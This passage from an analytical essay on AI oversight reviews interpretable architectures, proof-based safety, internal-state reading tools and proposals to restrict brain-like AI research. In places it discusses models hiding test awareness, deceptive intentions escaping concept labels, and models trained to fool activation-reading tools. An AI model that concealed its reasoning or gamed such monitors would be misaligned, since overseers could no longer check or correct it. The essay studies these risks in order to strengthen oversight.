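Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is much larger and much less thoroughly interpretable. It is a text diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used a program to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Just before the model chooses its tokens, an added component splits its internal state into three parts:

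internal state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from the library, and the model develops the unknown ones during training. Each possible token's score is the sum of the three parts' contributions, so an operator can calculate exactly how much a concept raised or lowered that score. The operator can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

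Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 89.3% of the model's token scores, but this figure includes the unknown concepts. If the known concepts contributed 5 points to a token's score, the unknown ones 4 and the remainder 1, the reported share would be 90%, but only half of the score would come from concepts that someone had labelled in advance.

The breakdown also starts very late in the model's computation. The added component holds about 4% of the model's parameters, and the other 96% determine which concepts are activated. An overseer could see that the model used the concept "academic publishing" in a sentence, but not why. The library consists mostly of topics, so it may not have a label for an intention to deceive.

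A post in an online discussion of the model, *Steerling-8B*, raises the related objection that training a model to match labels might make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this, because the concepts do change the scores. But a label can still misdescribe what its concept does. When Guide Labs had a language model judge how well the labels matched the tokens their concepts promoted, the average rating was 3.81 out of 5.

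Steerling-8B can also show which training passages an output resembles. Madsen and colleagues say this search finds similar text but doesn't show that those passages caused the output.

The model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks before its final training, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. After it learned to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a slightly different set of benchmarks, while five similar models averaged 45.4%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so interpretability may explain little of the gap.

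A better test is to train the same design with and without the concept component. Madsen and colleagues did this at several sizes, spanning roughly a thousandfold range of compute. The component made performance slightly worse, but the loss didn't grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. These are the developer's own tests and measures, but they suggest that a developer can label the last step of a model's computation with little loss of performance, while tracing the whole computation, as Gao and colleagues did, is still far from practical for a useful model.

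### Proving limits on behaviour

Another approach is to prove that a system will stay within certain limits, whether or not anyone understands how it thinks. David Dalrymple and colleagues set this out in *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs three things:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
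- **A verifier** checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

For example, suppose an AI system controls the flow of water into a tank 10 metres deep. Each minute, a tenth of the water drains away, and the system can add at most 0.8 metres:

next level ≤ 0.9 × current level + 0.8

If the level is 8 metres or less, the next level is at most 0.9 × 8 + 0.8 = 8 metres. A tank that starts below 8 metres will therefore never overflow, whatever the system does. The verifier needs to check only one line of arithmetic and the limit on the inflow, so the same check works whether the system is a transformer or a dish of neurons.

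But the proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the drain became partly blocked and only a twentieth of the water left each minute, the level could rise towards 16 metres, and the tank would overflow even though the proof contained no error. An engineer can measure a drain, but it is much harder to describe mathematically how a chatbot's answers might affect everyone who reads them.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this approach. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work with mathematical guarantees in areas such as power grids, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

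The programme has since become less ambitious about controlling AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI for the task because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to have many of the necessary skills soon. The new director, Ammann, gives a second reason for changing course in her May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

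ARIA now pays for tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and for eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. These projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The programme ends in late 2027.

Proofs about ordinary software already work. Ammann cites an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The obstacle was the labour of writing the proofs, which AI may greatly reduce. The most realistic use of proofs may therefore be to verify the software around a model, for example by proving that an agent can't open a network connection without permission. Such a proof would still hold if the model's architecture changed completely.

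### Predictors without goals

Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI systems that have no motive to misbehave. He leads the research at LawZero, a nonprofit designing a system called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's central part, a Predictor that only estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

Two features of the Predictor's training are meant to keep it honest. First, the training data would distinguish facts from claims. If a builder wrote that a bridge was safe, the data would record that the builder said so on a certain date, and the Predictor would have to infer why the builder said it. Ordinary language models instead learn to write what the builder would write. Second, training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers, so it would give it no incentive to manipulate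 people.

Separate code would handle any actions, and the Predictor would also act as a guardrail. It would compare p₁, the probability of harm if the system gives an answer, with p₀, the probability if it stays silent:

excess risk = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

If answering raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the excess would be about 2.3. With a limit of 1, the system would withhold the answer.

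Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The main reason is that causing a catastrophe would take many coordinated errors, all understating the danger, and nothing in training would push the errors in that direction. Suppose a catastrophe required 50 such errors and each had a one in ten chance. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 50 would be 1 in 10^50. But if a single false belief inside the network could cause all 50, the chance might be as high as one in ten. The argument depends heavily on how errors cluster in real neural networks, which is an empirical question.

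LawZero hasn't yet shown that the design works. Bengio and colleagues list what the data conversion must achieve but don't provide a finished method. Their proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. In a completed experiment, LawZero found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal states, but this doesn't test the Predictor.

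### Planners with explicit objectives

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would keep the goals but write them down. In a design he published in 2022, a system uses a world model to imagine the results of several possible plans, then carries out the one with the lowest cost:

cost = distance from the goal + penalties for breaking guardrails

A robot might find a short route to the kitchen that would knock someone over, and a longer one that wouldn't. If the distances were 1 and 3 and the penalty for hitting a person was 100, the totals would be 101 and 3, and a robot designed to choose the lowest total would take the longer route. LeCun argues that this design makes a system easier to control than a language model, because it can't choose a plan without considering the guardrails. Engineers could also change a penalty without retraining the whole system.

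However, a penalty applies only to harm the system foresees. If the world model doesn't predict that someone is about to step through a door, the quick route gets no penalty and the robot takes it. A system that searches hard for low-penalty plans may even favour those whose dangers its world model misses. It is also much harder to write a penalty for misleading a person than for hitting one.

Meta tested the planning part in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a world model with 1.2 billion parameters that learned mostly from video. Researchers showed it a picture of the result they wanted, and it planned the movements of a robot arm. Meta reported that it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else, in laboratories where it hadn't trained. This is evidence that such systems can plan, but the objective was to match a picture, so the experiment provides little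 evidence about whether guardrails would hold in a more capable system.

### Translating a model's internal states

If developers keep building opaque models, overseers need a way to read them afterwards. Anthropic's main attempt is the natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal numbers into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It works like this:

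1. The model reads some text, and researchers record its internal state, a list of numbers, at one token in one layer.
2. A modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes a description of the state.
3. A second modified copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the original numbers from the description alone.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, and trains the reconstructor to get closer.

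The usual score is the negative of the average squared error, so a perfect score is zero. If the original state were (2, −1, 3) and the reconstructor produced (1, −1, 5), the squared errors would be 1, 0 and 4, and the score would be about −1.67.

The reconstructor should be able to recover the state only if the description contains most of its information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions also became more informative during training, although nothing rewarded this directly. Anthropic uses the tool to examine models before release, and used it to find signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested, which the model hadn't written down.

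One way researchers have checked the descriptions is to edit one, have the reconstructor turn it back into numbers, and put those numbers into the model. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that Anthropic changed the model's outputs this way. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something the model was using, but only in those examples. Descriptions can also contain false claims, and they vary with the layer. Dubach recommends treating a repeated theme as a lead that needs independent confirmation.

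Researchers can also test the tool on questions whose answers they already know. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes versions trained on Qwen3-8B, an open model. In one test, the model read English essays by people with nine different native languages, and the researchers looked for each writer's native language in the tool's descriptions. They also gave Qwen3-8B the essays and asked it directly, using 32 wordings of the question. The comparison matters because a reading tool is most useful when it reveals something the model can't or won't say when asked.

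A good reconstruction can still come with a wrong explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this criticism to test awareness. A state described as the model's belief that it is being tested might only represent that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. Any of these would change in much the same way in Anthropic's checks. An evaluator could try to separate them by giving the model a real task formatted like a benchmark and a test that looks like ordinary work.

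The tool would also become less trustworthy if developers trained models to produce harmless-looking descriptions. Dubach worries that models would learn to satisfy the reader, and the same worry is a reason not to train a chain of thought to look good.

### A readable part of the model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) reports that some of a model's states are much easier to put into words than others, and that these states have a special role. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for connecting patterns inside the model with the words they make it more likely to produce. The method uses a Jacobian, which is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

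The researchers call the set of patterns they found the J-space. It lies in the middle layers and makes up only a small part of the model's activity, but the model can use its contents for many purposes. Once "France" is active there, for example, the model can name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it could no longer do more complicated reasoning.

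That experiment is the most important check, because it shows that the patterns affect what the model does. Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, compare the results with their theory of the human brain, in which a "workspace" shares selected information widely. They exchanged questions with the team while it was revising the report, and this exchange partly prompted some of the later findings. Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small example on an open model and points out that none of this shows whether Claude has experiences.

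If complicated plans have to pass through the J-space, overseers could focus on that small part of the model, much as they now focus on the chain of thought. This would give them something to check when a model reasons without writing its reasoning down. But a model can do many things without the J-space, and a harmful habit that needs no deliberation might never appear there.

### Reading other architectures

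The natural language autoencoder should be fairly easy to adapt to a looped transformer. In Inkling 2 Mini, for example, each repeated layer has three successive states per token. A verbalizer trained only on the first might misread the third, but developers could train it on all three. Developers could also use the tool to describe a continuous thought, which is a list of numbers like any other state. If the reconstructor couldn't accurately rebuild the thought from the description, overseers would at least know that the description left something out.

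Natural language autoencoders would be much harder to adapt to a system that doesn't use language. The verbalizer is a modified copy of the model it describes, and a copy of the laboratory robots' system couldn't write. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Anthropic first trained both copies on summaries of the text the model had just read, because training was otherwise unstable. The laboratory system reads no text, so its developers would need a separate language model and some other source of descriptions. The Jacobian lens could perhaps connect the system's internal patterns with its movements, but "this pattern makes the arm turn left" is less informative than a word.

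If a system kept learning, its translator would gradually become outdated. Developers could monitor the reconstruction error and retrain the translator when it rose, but the system might change faster than they could retrain. Living neurons present a more basic problem, because the CL1 has far too few electrodes to record the state of every cell.

The evidence that interpretability by design carries over to other architectures is somewhat better. Madsen and colleagues' concept component worked both in models that write one token at a time and in diffusion models, though both kinds were built on transformers and produced text.

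### What a regulator could measure

Inspectors can already test shutdown and rollback. The research on interpretability and proof makes a few further requirements practical:

| Requirement | How to check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an opaque model with a simple one, when the data fit in a table | Run both on the same past cases | Whether the past decisions were fair |
| Prove that the software around a model enforces its limits | Run a proof checker | Harm the model can do within the limits |
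| Show that a named concept or circuit drives a behaviour | Remove it, then remove everything else | Every other behaviour |
| Show that a reading tool works on this model | Look for facts the inspector already knows | Whether it finds what nobody expected |
| Report how much of the output comes from concepts | Recalculate it, with labelled concepts counted separately | Why the model activated those concepts |

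Rudin proposed a version of the first requirement in 2019. A company that introduced an opaque model for a high-stakes decision would have to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same problem. This would take little effort, and a court or hospital could then ask whether any extra accuracy was worth giving up an interpretable model.

A regulator couldn't reasonably demand a complete explanation of a frontier model, because nobody can produce one. It also couldn't demand proof that a model has no hidden goals. LawZero's argument is the most developed attempt at such a proof, but it applies to a system that LawZero is still designing.

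Requiring a minimum interpretability score would be a mistake for now. Steerling-8B's 89.3% figure, the size of a sparse model's circuits, and an autoencoder's reconstruction error measure different things, so a rule that required models to be "80% interpretable" would mean something different for each architecture.

For the laboratory robots' system, the second requirement would be the most useful. Regulators could require the company to prove that its separate checking program blocks every instruction involving a listed chemical, however much the system has learned. An inspector could verify the proof without understanding the system, but someone would still have to put the right chemicals on the list.

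## Can research on an architecture be stopped before it works?

Compute thresholds, ability tests and safety cases all need a system to apply to, or at least a plan for one. A government could act earlier by restricting research that might lead to a dangerous architecture. This would be an extreme step, and whether it is justified depends mainly on how much warning people would get before a new design became dangerous.

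### The argument for a sudden arrival

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks there would be almost no warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at essentially all mental work. He expects a "brain-like" design to reach it instead, probably in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes starts from the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, which he thinks all learn in roughly the same way. Their design must be simple enough to fit in the human genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning exists, and that nobody has worked it out yet.

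Byrnes guesses that training such a system would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new system would need at most about 2 × 10^22. That is a fifth of the EU's usual threshold for general-purpose models and a five-thousandth of California's threshold. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten Nvidia H100s, which could finish the training in about 23 days at top speed.

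The system would also improve very quickly once anyone noticed it. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful long before it can match an expert. A brain-like system would have to learn almost everything for itself, as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. People would ignore it until it could do something language models couldn't, and by then its developers would have done most of the hard work. Byrnes estimates that the remaining research would take 0 to 30 person-years of work and be finished within two years. The system might become superintelligent while its developers were still testing it, before any rules that begin at release applied.

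This is probably the best argument for restricting research, but Byrnes doesn't draw that conclusion. He thinks government regulation of people who experiment with small models and publish the results is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He would rather researchers work out now how to make brain-like systems safe.

### Why others expect more warning

Ryan Greenblatt argued in a reply to Byrnes that weaker versions of the design would come first, and that developers would combine them with language models and run them on far more hardware than the final version needed. He expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to have built a system that could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He also doubts that AlphaZero supports Byrnes, because he estimates that it took 30 to 300 times more compute to reach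 a strongly superhuman level than to reach a skilled human's.

Another reply was that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain's method may therefore combine perhaps 20 separate ideas, and a machine with only some of them should already show some ability. Byrnes accepts that partial versions might work a little, but he thinks they would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would take much notice.

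The amount of compute needed is also in dispute. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, an older forum post, estimates that a human brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP in 30 years of learning and predicts that human-level AI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4.

Gradual progress seems more likely, because a half-finished design with obvious promise would attract money and hardware. But governments may still have little time. California reviews its compute threshold only once a year, so a warning of little more than a year could be over before the law changed. Training could also be hard to police even if it takes more computation than Byrnes expects. One of the replies estimated that a human lifetime of computation is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 15 times his figure, and that this much training cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost $30,000 within five years.

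### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for stopping such research comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

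The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The limits on training would be much lower than today's thresholds:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

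Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so breaking the ban with unmonitored chips would be very slow.

But this protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 a little over four years from now, and the same 16 chips could train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone is estimated to have cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on compute can't last without such restrictions.

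The treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train dangerous systems outside monitored facilities
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would presumably include many kinds of neuromorphic hardware

A technical body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, which means that the government must monitor it. Countries couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities. The restrictions could extend to brain-inspired AI if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could redraw the boundaries with immediate effect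 for 30 days.

The list of approved techniques would control architecture even more directly. A company could train a looped transformer with 10^23 FLOP only if looping was on the list.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that might be doing restricted research. Whistleblowers would get protection and could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

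This would probably work fairly well against large language models, which need many specialists and a lot of chips. It would work much less well against the kind of project Byrnes describes, even though such projects are the best justification for restricting research. A run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would legally need approval, but ten H100s are below the limit for monitored hardware, so inspectors might never learn of it. Scher and colleagues admit that an effort to develop another kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

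### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, which doesn't exist yet. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and all known life builds its DNA from one form and its proteins from the other. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warns that many immune defences recognise molecules by their shape, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium. Most of its natural predators might not be able to eat it. It could spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

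Some of the scientists had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that these bacteria could be 10 to 30 years away.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria "not be permitted" and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making two key components, a complete mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins. They rejected making a safer, weakened version because somebody could remove its safeguards fairly easily. They didn't want new restrictions on work with individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

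The scientists meant their warning to start a discussion, and it has no legal force. Several of them planned meetings for 2025 in France, Britain and Singapore to let others scrutinise the findings and to discuss how to prevent the risks.

### How far the comparison holds

A ban needs a clear definition of what it forbids. Chemists can test whether a molecule is left-handed or right-handed, and they know which components a mirror bacterium would need. But nobody knows what the components of brain-like AI would be, so the draft treaty has to define much of the forbidden research by its results, such as a large improvement in general ability. A researcher may not know those results until the experiment is over.

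The number of people who could break the ban also matters. Creating a mirror bacterium would take large investments and major technical advances. By contrast, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, according to Scher and colleagues, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known.

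Society would give up very little by never making mirror bacteria, since there are other ways to produce mirror molecules. It would give up a great deal by stopping progress in general-purpose AI, possibly including new medicines, and companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the technology. A halt to AI research is therefore much harder to agree on, even among people who accept that the danger is real.

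Violations would also be easier to detect in biology than in AI. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA, which few laboratories need. AI researchers need chips and software that people buy for many other reasons.

Mirror life is the easier case on all four points, so it is weak evidence that a general ban on AI research would work. It is better evidence that narrow bans would. For example, a ban on latent reasoning in the largest models would affect only a few companies, and engineers could check designs against a limit on opaque serial depth.

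The two cases are more alike in their timing. The biologists gave their warning before any company depended on mirror bacteria, and brain-like AI is at a similar stage, while language models are long past it.

### Objections to a ban

A ban could draw attention to the idea it was meant to suppress. Researchers would learn little from a general ban on superintelligence work, but from a ban on a particular learning method they would learn which one officials think will work. Under the draft treaty, researchers could ask the technical body where the boundaries lay, and its answers might gradually reveal the most promising research. The biologists could publish their warning at acceptable risk because the missing steps were so difficult, but a warning about an algorithm that runs on ten chips might do more harm than good.

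A ban might also drive researchers to hide their work. Outsiders then couldn't examine it, and the people most willing to break the law would be the ones making progress. Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban would slow the field even if a few people ignored it. They point out that after the Cold War, an international centre helped keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Their argument seems right for research that needs a large team, but less so for work that three people could do at home.

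The precedents for controlling ideas are mixed. Scher and colleagues cite US arms export rules that restricted encryption until 1996. Byrnes cites US export restrictions on an algorithm as a failure because they didn't stop it from spreading and a court found them unconstitutional.

A ban might also block safer designs. By the European Commission's shortcut for estimating compute, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, the language model with labelled concepts, took at least 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would have had to approve the training run, and the model's unusual concept component would have had to be on the approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for work it judged safe, but Byrnes warns that many people working on powerful new designs already describe their research in terms of "controllability" or "interpretability". He thinks most of them are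 sincere but mistaken. A loose exemption for safer architectures could therefore let through the research that worries him most, while a strict one could stop Guide Labs from training models like Steerling-8B.

### Notification and review before publication

A government could require researchers to report certain discoveries without banning the work. The draft treaty includes a secure channel for people who make a restricted discovery by accident, and a country could set one up without joining a treaty. The duty to report would need a trigger that researchers could measure. For example, they might have to notify an authority if a new method matched the best known one with a fifth of the training compute. The transformer's gain of 7.2 times would have met that trigger, if it had been visible in small experiments, but would have fallen short of a tenfold one.

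Notification would take little effort and give officials some time to respond. It would help less in Byrnes's scenario, because the new design would look unimpressive until very late. But if he is right that up to two years might remain after that, a confidential report at the start of that period would be far more useful than a safety report at release.

Requiring review before publication goes further. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it. A 1951 law lets agencies impose secrecy on patent applications, but it would not cover most AI research, which people can post online without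 applying for a patent.

A voluntary system might be more practical. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. AI conferences and the websites that host papers could hold back the few papers that report a very large gain in efficiency until independent experts have read them. This would sometimes delay harmless work. The experts would also learn any dangerous ideas in the papers, so there should be few experts.

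Such a review can stop thousands of people from copying a discovery, though it can't stop those who made the discovery from using it. Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would require excellent secrecy and one group far enough ahead to use its lead for safety tests. Even then, he expects the slowdown to gain months at best.
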